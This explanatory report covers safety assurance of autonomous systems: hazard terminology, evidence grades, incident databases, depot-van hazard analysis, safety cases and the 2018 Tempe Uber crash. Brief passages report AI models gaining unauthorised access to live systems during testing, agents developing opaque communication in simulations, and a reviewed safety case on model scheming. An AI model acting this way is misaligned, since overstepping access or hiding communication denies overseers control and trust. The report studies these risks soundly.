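# Risks of careless deployment of autonomous systems: documented and speculative hazards

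## Autonomous systems, hazards and grades of evidence

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example, but aircraft flight controls, trading programs and some weapons also qualify. So do AI agents, which are built on a language model and act through software tools such as a web browser. Autonomous systems can work in places too dangerous for people, or react faster than a person could. They can also injure people, lose money or damage other systems before anyone can step in.

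In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But specialists in robotics and software verification, reporting on a joint workshop, concluded that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved" (*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, edited by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026). Assurance means justifying confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

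Definitions of "autonomous system" differ on whether the system must use AI. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* counts a system as autonomous only if it contains AI-based components. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, requires only that the system can make decisions free from direct human control. The York definition is better for studying hazards because a trading program that follows fixed rules can outpace its supervisors just as much as one that learned its behaviour from data.

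### The basic terms, applied to one taxi

In a driverless taxi that carries passengers around a single city, the hardware and software that do all the driving make up the automated driving system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) defines this driving to include steering and braking, which happen over milliseconds, and choices such as when to overtake, which happen over seconds. It excludes the choice of destination, so the passenger decides where to go, but the system overtakes without anyone's approval.

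The taxi's operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds and situations its designers built it for (engineers call them the operational design domain). Suppose they cover driving in a mapped part of the city, at up to 80 kilometres an hour, in rain but not in floods. When the taxi cannot continue, it should make a safe stop, for instance by parking at the kerb.

Suppose heavy rain one night fills an underpass with half a metre of water. The taxi's software classifies the water as wet road, and the taxi drives on.

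- The **failure mode**, the particular way in which the system comes to behave unsafely, is treating deep water as road.
- The **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Here it is a taxi moving towards deep water without slowing.
- The **harm** is the injury to the passenger or the damage to the car. It may never come, if the water turns out to be shallower than it looked or the taxi stops in time.
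- The **risk** combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be.

No part of this taxi broke in the underpass, and every camera and computer worked as its makers intended, so an investigator who looked only for broken parts would find nothing wrong. The Commission defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of some intended behaviour because of a fault. It therefore has a separate heading, "operational safety", for hazards that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection, fog or low sun, or a foreseeable mistake by a passenger or another road user.

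Deciding how much risk is too much is harder. The Commission calls a risk unreasonable if, within the system's operating conditions, the overall level of risk is higher than with a human driver in comparable services and situations. Regulators can measure this, but the comparison excludes the flood, which lies outside the taxi's operating conditions. Hawkins and colleagues cover such cases by asking for two arguments, one that the system is safe inside its operating conditions and another that it remains safe when it leaves them. They also doubt that a direct comparison with human drivers is always the right test, since people may tolerate a different level of risk from a machine. They leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others.

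### What makes an operation complex

A driverless taxi has a more complex job than a driverless train on a fenced track, partly because it shares the road with people who behave unpredictably. They step out between parked cars, wave a driver through against the lights, or open a door into traffic. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists many entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, including one for a robotaxi that reportedly hit an open car door in San Francisco in January 2026.

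The surroundings change as well. Roadworks appear overnight and maps go out of date. The problem also arises underground. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the radio signal may drop out. Its engineers had to make sure that after such a failure it could retrace its path and land safely, without hitting the walls or, at worst, starting a fire.

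The machine also depends on other systems. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, give the example of an autonomous ship, which has to work with ports and docking services. They argue that safety assurance often focuses too narrowly on the technology and its overall performance figures. The taxi likewise relies on a mobile network, traffic signals, and perhaps remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer its queries or suggest a path without driving it. Even if each of these works properly by itself, problems can arise when they work together. The York guidance, although it is about complex environments, covers one autonomous system at a time and does not explicitly address the extra problems of several working together.

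### Signs of careless deployment

An accident in a complex setting does not show that anyone was careless. The Commission's list of definitions has no entry for careless deployment, though it does refer to situations and errors that are "reasonably foreseeable", which is a start. An outsider cannot inspect a company's state of mind. An outsider with access to the documents can, however, check for four signs:

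- **A foreseeable hazard that nobody analysed.** Heavy rain floods underpasses. If the taxi company's hazard analysis has no entry for standing water, the gap is there on paper, whether or not a taxi ever gets wet.
- **A safeguard that someone switched off without a substitute.** The company might disable an emergency brake because false alarms jolt the passengers, and put nothing in its place.
- **A fix that nobody verified.** After one taxi enters a flood, the company updates the software and returns the fleet to service without trying the new version on water.
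- **A warning that someone did not pass on.** A remote assistant notices taxis driving through deep puddles and writes it down, but the note never reaches the engineers.

These four signs concern a company's conduct, so luck does not affect them. A company can show all four and go a year without a crash, or show none and still have one. The signs also have to be judged by what people could have known at the time, so applying them depends heavily on what counts as "foreseeable". The flooded underpass is an easy case. Atherton also lists a harder one, a robotaxi that reportedly caught fire after driving over a firework in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Fireworks in an American street are predictable on that date, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a competent analyst would have thought of one setting fire to a car from below.

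A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, should reveal such gaps before deployment.

### Five grades of evidence

Claims about hazards rest on very different kinds of support. Five grades keep them apart. The taxi examples are invented.

| Grade | What the evidence is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established in operation | It happened in real use, and an investigation traced how | Investigators read the logs of a flooded taxi and find that its software classed the water as road |
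| Observed in operation | It happened in real use, but its cause is not settled | A video shows the taxi driving into the water, and nobody has explained why |
| Demonstrated in tests | An experiment or trial produced it under stated conditions | On a test track, the taxi drives into a pool 40 centimetres deep in two runs out of ten |
| Argued | It rests on theory, analogy or simulation | Engineers reason that the sensors cannot measure depth, so the taxi will sooner or later enter a flood |
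| Unsubstantiated report | Someone said that it happened, without evidence that others can check | An anonymous post describes a flooded taxi but gives no place, date or picture |

Simulation belongs with argument because a simulated machine has only the properties its makers gave it. One project in the workshop report involved a robotic arm for catching space debris. Some of its requirements looked satisfactory in simulation, but experiments on a physical test rig then exposed the limits of the real hardware. A trial counts as a test if the system itself is real, even when its surroundings are not, as with a real taxi on an artificial road or a real AI agent in a mock office. A computer model of the taxi is a simulation.

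A grade describes the current evidence and can change. If someone finds the logs behind the anonymous post, the claim may move directly from unsubstantiated to established.

The best-known classification of AI harms sorts events by something else. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes incidents from hazards. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, put it, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legal rights, or to the environment, communities or property. An AI hazard is an event or situation from which such harm could plausibly follow, and near misses belong here. If the flood wrecks the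 taxi, that is an AI incident. If the taxi stops a metre short, it is an AI hazard. (An engineer uses "hazard" for the dangerous state of the taxi and would find the same hazard in both stories.)

The OECD distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether harm occurred, while the five grades rate how well anyone knows what happened. A near miss with full logs and a finished investigation is therefore only a hazard for the OECD, even though its evidence gets the best grade. A drowning that one website reports and nobody can confirm would be an AI incident if it happened, but its evidence gets the worst grade. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposed reporting form, which has 29 fields. One ranks severity, from hazard up to disaster, and another is for supporting material. A third records how the AI system relates to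 the event, with options such as direct cause, contributing factor and human error. No field records how strong the evidence for that link is.

Not every item in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards is something that went wrong in real use. In September 2026, the list included entries on a warning by China's minister of state security and on AI agents that developed opaque ways of communicating in simulated environments. Language models sort news stories into incidents and hazards, and when articles about one event get different labels, the monitor uses the most common one. The OECD states in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that it does not independently verify the stories.

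### Grading the claim, not the label

A phrase like "the flooded taxi" covers several claims, each of which gets its own grade. The first, that a taxi entered the water, may be beyond doubt. The second, that its software misclassified the water, needs an investigation. The third, that driverless taxis in general cannot cope with floods, needs far more evidence than a single incident provides.

The same care applies to AI agents, where the labels are more dramatic. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an entry in the OECD's monitor, concerns models made by the AI company Anthropic. During security evaluations between April and July 2026, the models gained unauthorised access to live systems at three organisations because the test environments were misconfigured. The claim "an AI agent acted without authority" is therefore at least observed in operation.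 It would count as established if an investigation had traced the cause, but the entry is a machine-written summary of news articles. The claim "AI agents escape human control for good" is argued, because it is a forecast about future systems and the entry describes no lasting loss of control. Calling both "rogue AI" would wrongly present evidence of the event as evidence for the forecast.

A grade measures only how far to trust the claim that a hazard can occur, and by what route. Assessing risk also requires separate estimates of probability and severity. If investigators traced exactly how one driverless taxi drove into a flood, the hazard would be established even if it never recurred in ten million trips. The fear that one bad update could make every taxi in a fleet run red lights at the same moment might rest on argument alone, but it would still deserve attention because so many people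 could die.

### Why incident records undercount

Counting entries in the incident collections doesn't readily give the probabilities, though the counts are growing. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. By early December 2026, the OECD's monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

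But both collections depend heavily on what journalists report, and the OECD thinks its list is likely only a subset of what happens. Near misses are probably the events most often left out. A taxi that stops a metre from the water at three in the morning, with nobody aboard, makes no news, and the only record may be in the company's logs. Reporting duties can recover some of this information. The European Commission, for example, requires manufacturers to send approval authorities data on how their vehicles perform in use, though that data may still be missing from a public database.

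Language also affects which incidents are recorded. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) searched for incidents it had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. Atherton, who compiles its roundups, later worked backwards through local reporting in Kosovo and found a group of cases that had received little or no attention abroad and were missing from the database because nobody had looked for them. Some entries are also added years after the incident. The 148 that the database added between May and July 2026 include one about earthquake alerts on Android phones that reportedly failed to warn millions of people in February 2023.

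Other errors can inflate the count. The OECD's software gathers articles on an event for four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event, so a crash that stays in the news may appear twice. Entries may also increase because of more reporting or searching, even if the number of accidents stays the same. The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they seem to get more media attention. Atherton's batch contains 18 entries on robots, vehicles and other systems acting in the physical world, many of them about robotaxis. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. They partly reflect what he was researching at the time.

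## How safety assurance works, from hazard analysis to safety case

Safety engineers try to find hazards before a system enters service. They describe what the system will do and where, look for ways it could cause harm, and rate how serious each one is. The ratings help them decide which safety requirements to write and how strictly to enforce them. They then design and build the system, check it against the requirements, and set out in a safety case why anyone should believe it is safe enough. Once the system is running, they watch for signs that those reasons no longer hold.

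In practice, the order is less tidy because a safeguard can introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of fire. Engineers who cannot remove the fuel or ignition sources may add a suppression system, and must then work out how that system could fail.

### A driverless depot and its eight hazards

A parcel depot is simpler than a city street, so the method is easier to follow there. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses a prototype in which delivery vans drive themselves between the drop-off lane, the washing bay, the chargers and the loading dock. Sensors around the depot track every vehicle and pedestrian, and a central computer sends each van a path ten times a second. Each van also has a radar and camera, which can trigger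 an emergency brake. Workers on foot can press buttons that stop every van within 10 metres. The operating conditions include a top speed of 15 miles (24 kilometres) an hour and no satellite positioning.

To find hazards, the authors took each function of the system and applied four guide words to it: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For the radio link, "loss" means that a van gets no new path, and "intermittent" means that the path arrives late. For the accelerator, "more than intended" means that the van speeds up without a command. They ended up with eight hazards:

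- The van's own obstacle detection fails.
- The van's brakes fail.
- The van accelerates when it should not.
- The radio link fails, so no new path arrives.
- The radio link comes and goes, so new paths arrive late.
- The depot's sensors go blind.
- The central computer mispredicts how things will move and sends a wrong path.
- The emergency stop does not work.

In every case, the outcome they considered was a collision with a pedestrian. Such a list can be written without a van ever hitting anyone, so its entries count as "argued" on the five grades of evidence. The list is also incomplete. "Less than intended" clearly applies to brakes that work only weakly, but no entry covers them. All eight entries are also malfunctions. If a worker crouches behind a pallet and every sensor fails to detect him while working to specification, the van may hit him without any of the eight having occurred.

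### Turning a hazard into an integrity level

Pandey and colleagues rated their hazards under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, which deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains the arithmetic. Engineers score each hazardous event on three scales:

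- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that an average driver would find it difficult or impossible to avoid the harm.

They then add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is 6 or less, or any score is zero, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the loss of both rear lights as an example of level A, the loss of brake lights as B, and an airbag that inflates for no reason as D.

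In the depot, the ratings depend on whether the vans are slow (under 10 miles an hour) or fast (10 to 25), and on whether people can walk among them.

| Safety goal | Slow, access restricted | Fast, access restricted | Fast, access open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles by itself and avoids them | QM | QM | B |
| The brakes stop the van even if one part fails | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
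| The radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| The depot's sensors detect obstacles in the van's path | QM | A | C |
| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

Based on the table, the vans should start at low speed in areas where people are kept out, and go faster among pedestrians only after much more work.

The paper does not give the three scores behind each rating, but some can be worked out. It rates the severity of a collision at 25 miles an hour as S3. Level C needs a total of 9, so exposure and controllability must add up to 6, either as E4 and C2 or as E3 and C3. In either case, one more point would have produced level D. Schildbach expects driverless vehicles to score C3 in general, since there may be nobody aboard who can take over. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) adds that other road users can often do little to control the event. The rating is therefore calculated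 from judgements on which engineers could easily differ by a point.

That point can be expensive, because the level determines how rigorous the rest of the work must be. For random hardware faults, Schildbach gives a target of 10 failures per billion hours at level D and 100 at levels B and C. Software has no such failure rate, because its errors usually come from mistakes in the requirements or the code. The level therefore mainly governs how the software is developed.

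### Requirements, design and verification

A safety goal is too general to build from. For the depot van, the goal of a monitored radio link becomes a requirement to stop if the link breaks or lags by more than three seconds. The designers then decide which parts will carry out that requirement. They try to keep those parts small and separate from the rest of the system, because complexity causes faults and makes them harder to find.

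Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into validation and verification. Validation checks whether the depot would be safe if the system met every requirement. In verification, engineers show that the detailed specifications match the requirements, that the finished system matches the specifications, and that anything else in the system does no harm. The last part is easy to forget. For example, a programmer who needs one trigonometric function may install a whole software library, leaving unused code in the van's software.

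Tests contribute to all of this, but engineers cannot feasibly run enough of them to confirm the very low failure rates that critical systems need. Engineers therefore also have to understand how the design works.

### Fault trees, failure modes and unsafe commands

Once engineers have a design, they can trace hazards through its parts. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) distinguishes top-down methods, which start from an effect and look for causes, from bottom-up methods, which start from a cause and look for effects. ISO 26262 recommends or requires combining the two, depending on the integrity level.

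A fault tree works from the top down. Suppose the top event is "van hits a worker who steps into its lane". For that to happen, the central computer must send a bad path and the van's automatic braking must also fail, so an AND gate joins the two. The automatic braking fails if the van's sensors miss the worker or its brakes fail, so an OR gate joins those. With invented probabilities of 1 in 1,000 for the bad path, 1 in 500 for the sensors and 1 in 100,000 for the brakes, the top event has a probability of about 0.001 × (0.002 + 0.00001), or two in a million. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If low sun could dazzle the depot's cameras and the van's camera at the same time, the true probability would be much higher.

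Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from failures to their effects. An engineer takes one component, such as the van's radio receiver, and lists how it can fail. It might go silent, deliver messages late or garble them. For each failure, the engineer writes down what the van would do and what would detect the problem. Silence triggers the three-second stop, but a garbled path that still looks sensible may trigger nothing, in which case the message needs an error check.

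Both methods look mainly for things that break. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which the parts interact unsafely and, as Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, puts it, "none of which may have failed". It treats safety as a matter of control, and Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
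2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe in some situation.
4. Work out how each of these could come about.

For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a command can be hazardous. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop a safe one too soon or apply it too long. Descriptions of these hazards are meant to be specific. An example from *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023), "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving", names the controller, the command and the situation that makes it dangerous.

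Applying the method to the depot quickly reveals hazards missing from the list of eight. The emergency button stops vans within 10 metres, but a "fast" van by definition needs more than 10 metres to stop. If a worker presses the button when such a van is 15 metres away, the van receives no stop command, even though the button, radio and brakes all work. The central computer also stores the last ten seconds of the depot's state so that it can resume after a power cut. If somebody walks into a lane during the cut, the computer could restart a van along that lane because the stored state shows it as clear.

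STPA does not produce probabilities, so it complements fault tree analysis rather than replacing it. Like every hazard analysis method, it depends on the skill and experience of the people using it.

### What the main standards cover

No single standard covers all of this. Five documents matter most for autonomous vehicles and similar machines:

| Standard or guide | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems |
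| ISO 21448 | Unsafe behaviour of a road vehicle without any malfunction |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products |
| AMLAS, from York | Components that use machine learning |
| SACE version 1.1, from York | Whole autonomous systems in complex settings, up to deployment |

The crouching worker falls under ISO 21448, whose subject engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. Here the engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the vehicle then misbehaves. *STEAM & MoSAFE* writes this as a product of probabilities:

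P(misbehaviour and situation) = P(misbehaviour, given the situation) × P(situation)

If a van meets a half-hidden worker on one trip in 1,000 and fails to brake in one such meeting out of 50, both happen on one trip in 50,000. Engineers compare this result with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum crash rate for each severity class. The probability of meeting the situation is often the least reliable part of this calculation. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), some researchers estimate it from records of human driving, but an automated vehicle may drive differently and so meet different situations.

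*Risk Management Core* (2023) found that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, while UL 4600 covers risk assessment explicitly.

### The eight stages of SACE

The York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues extends an existing safety process with the steps that autonomy makes necessary. It has eight stages, each of which also produces part of the safety case.

1. **Operating context.** Engineers define what the system may do by itself, where, and in which scenarios. The level of detail matters. A description of an office should give the material of the doors, because some sensors cannot detect translucent ones.
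2. **Hazardous scenarios.** At each decision, engineers compare what is really there, what the system believes is there, and what it could do next. A robot that wrongly believes its path is clear may drive into someone. A car that stops for a cyclist who does not exist may get hit from behind.
3. **Safe operating concept.** They write safety requirements for the whole system, along with tighter limits for when something goes wrong. A shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors might continue only at low speed.
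4. **Safety requirements.** They break these requirements down for subsystems and components, and check at each level that the original intent has survived.
5. **Design.** They choose an architecture that can tolerate faults and surprises, and someone independent reviews it.
6. **Hazardous failures.** They ask what the chosen design could still do wrong even if it met every requirement. A shuttle's cameras might misjudge the distance to the footpath in low, bright sun.
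7. **Operation outside the context.** The system has to notice that it is leaving its operating conditions and then keep the risk low. A car might use its fastest wiper setting as a sign that the rain has become too heavy.
8. **Verification.** Engineers test the system, simulate it or prove properties of it mathematically, and justify why their checks are enough.

Most of the changes in version 1.1 (July 2026) are to the last stage's verification documents and the argument pattern that uses them. The second stage is probably the most useful addition for autonomous systems. In the depot, it would have led the analysts to ask what happens when the computer wrongly classifies a lane as empty, whether or not anything has broken. But SACE stops at deployment and leaves the monitoring of a running system to other guidance.

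### A small safety case and its defeaters

Representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies, covering fields from rail to nuclear power, met in 2024 to discuss autonomous inspection robots. As Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report, the evidence they wanted included a safety case from the early stages of design, when changes are still cheap. Even the depot's three-second rule is enough to build a small one:

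- **Claim:** A van that loses its radio link stops before it leaves the stretch of floor that its own sensors could see.
- **Argument:** The sensors reach 10 metres. The van stops after three seconds without a message, and at 15 miles an hour it travels 10 metres in three seconds.
- **Evidence:** Test reports confirm the range of the sensors and the timing of the stop.

A defeater is a reason why such an argument may fail, and engineers often phrase it as an "unless" clause. Here it would be "unless the van travels further than 10 metres in three seconds". At 15 miles an hour, or 6.7 metres a second, the van covers about 20 metres in that time, twice the range of its sensors. The wrong figure comes from Pandey and colleagues' own justification of the rule. Perfect test results for the sensors and the timer would not have revealed the mistake, because it lies in the argument that connects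 those results to the claim.

To correct the rule, the engineers must cut the time by more than half, because the van also needs room to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 4.5 metres to stop. That leaves 5.5 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, for waiting before it brakes. Alternatively, the engineers could argue that the van's own obstacle detection keeps working when the link drops and would brake for a worker. That may well be true, so the mistake does not prove the depot unsafe. But the safety case would then need evidence that the obstacle detection works instead of evidence for the rule.

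*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies, conditions in the field that differ from those assumed, and weak evidence. One of the fallacies, circular reasoning, fits another passage of the depot analysis. There, the van's own obstacle detection is rated only level B in the most dangerous setting, on the grounds that the on-board emergency brake gives some control over the situation. This is circular because the brake relies on the same obstacle detection whose failure is being rated.

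The taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments from ten papers, since few safety cases are public. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers for *Defeater Cards* and concluded that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, often without noting who raised an objection or why someone dismissed it. They propose a standard card for each defeater, which would also record what risk remains after the fix and what should prompt another review.

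Some defeaters appear only in service. Engineers can watch for them with safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep a metre away from pedestrians. If it often comes closer, something is wrong with the car or with the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. UL 4600 has extensive requirements for such indicators. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises discussions at a 2024 seminar, where specialists also held that the safety case of an autonomous system has to change as the system and its surroundings do. Whether anyone acts on the indicators depends on safety management.

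### The charge of confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all fourteen people aboard. Its manufacturer had produced a safety case between 2001 and 2004. *DesCert* (2022) recounts that this document drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should not meet outside the combustion chamber. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) reports that its writers assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying was safe.

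Leveson concludes that developers should try to show when a system becomes unsafe, instead of arguing that it is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) support safety cases, and all three also worked on SACE. They reject some of the criticisms, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible.

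Outside reviewers can check a developer's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an independent review of a safety case in which the AI company Google DeepMind argued that its model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers report important gaps, which they attribute to the state of the field and not to this developer alone. They also worry that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing their safety cases.

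However, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, notes that outside reviewers usually take part only occasionally, mostly towards the end. It therefore recommends a systematic, documented search for defeaters throughout development. Engineers can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe and see how much of it they can refute. This comes close to what Leveson wants, although the same people may still do the searching.

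Neither side has much data. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they are. The Nimrod accident is good evidence that a careless safety case can hide a danger. It is much weaker evidence about careful ones, because Haddon-Cave also found that a properly made safety case would have prevented the loss.

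### Why machine learning strains the method

Safety assurance depends on people understanding the design well enough to explain why it is safe. With machine learning, engineers train a neural network on many examples instead of writing down how the system should recognise a pedestrian. The training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network's answers are mostly right.

Engineers cannot verify the network against a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, because none exists. Safety requirements refer to people and vehicles, but the network processes pixels, and participants in the 2024 seminar regarded the link between the two as an open problem. It is also hard to show that the weights do nothing else that might cause harm. The network may work on every test image and still fail on a new image that a person would consider similar.

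AMLAS gives developers a process for building the assurance argument for a learned component, but a better component does not by itself make a system safe. The seminar's participants called a "safety metric" for a machine-learned component a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand might be acceptable in a slow van with a second set of sensors but not in a fast van that lacks them.

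Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying on the learned part as little as possible and putting a simpler, conventionally engineered guard around it. This works well when the guard can check safety without machine learning. For example, a neural network can steer a drone freely as long as an ordinary navigation system can override it at the edge of the permitted airspace. The depot's speed limit could work the same way.

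Stopping for a worker is harder, because the guard has to detect the worker too. If the guard uses machine learning to do this, it raises the same doubts as the system it guards. A simple emergency brake without machine learning is easier to assure, but it covers only some kinds of collision and may brake hard when nothing is there.

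## Systems that misread their surroundings

A driverless car can brake for a pedestrian only if its software detects something ahead and predicts a collision. It does this in several steps, and a mistake in one step carries over into the next. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, call the car's constantly updated description of its surroundings a "world model". The software that chooses the car's path has to trust this model because it has nothing else to check it against. If the model is wrong, the software may make a fatal choice that would have been sensible had the model been right.

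### From the sensors to the brakes

The chain has four main steps:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings. Cameras record the most detail, but they do badly in low light and in scenes that mix glare with deep shadow. If no sensor picks up a pedestrian, she is missing from the world model and the brakes get no command.
2. **Detection and classification.** Software, often a neural network, picks out objects and labels each one. If it misses a person (a false negative), the planner sees empty road. If it reports a person who is not there (a false positive), the car may brake for nothing.
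3. **Prediction.** From the label and the past movement of each object, the software estimates where the object will go. It may expect a pedestrian with the label "vehicle" to move along a lane like a car.
4. **Planning.** The software chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted paths. If they leave the lane free, it has no reason to slow down.

Manufacturers combine several kinds of sensor so that one can make up for another's weaknesses, which helps mostly with the first two steps. Molloy and McDermid add that cameras now rarely fail outright, and that intermittent faults and processing errors are harder to control. They accept that every world model is slightly late and imprecise, but call it a "hazardous internal system state" when the model differs significantly from the real street.

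### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs and videos. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 miles (71 kilometres) an hour in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing the road on foot from the car's left.

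| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
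| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away, and no component reported a fault. But the software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and because of two design features, the wrong labels led to wrong predictions.

One problem was that whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. A few positions in a row would have shown something moving steadily across the road. Instead, the software assumed that an unknown object was stationary, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably travel along that lane.

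The other was that the software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, that path was no longer possible.

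### Why the car did not brake

The software then recognised an emergency but did not brake. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

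After the pause, the car would brake if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The design ruled out hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour. It had slowed slightly before then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

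A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the jerk limit mattered at least as much as the one-second pause. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had begun braking immediately within Uber's limits, the deceleration would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 24 miles an hour.

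The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

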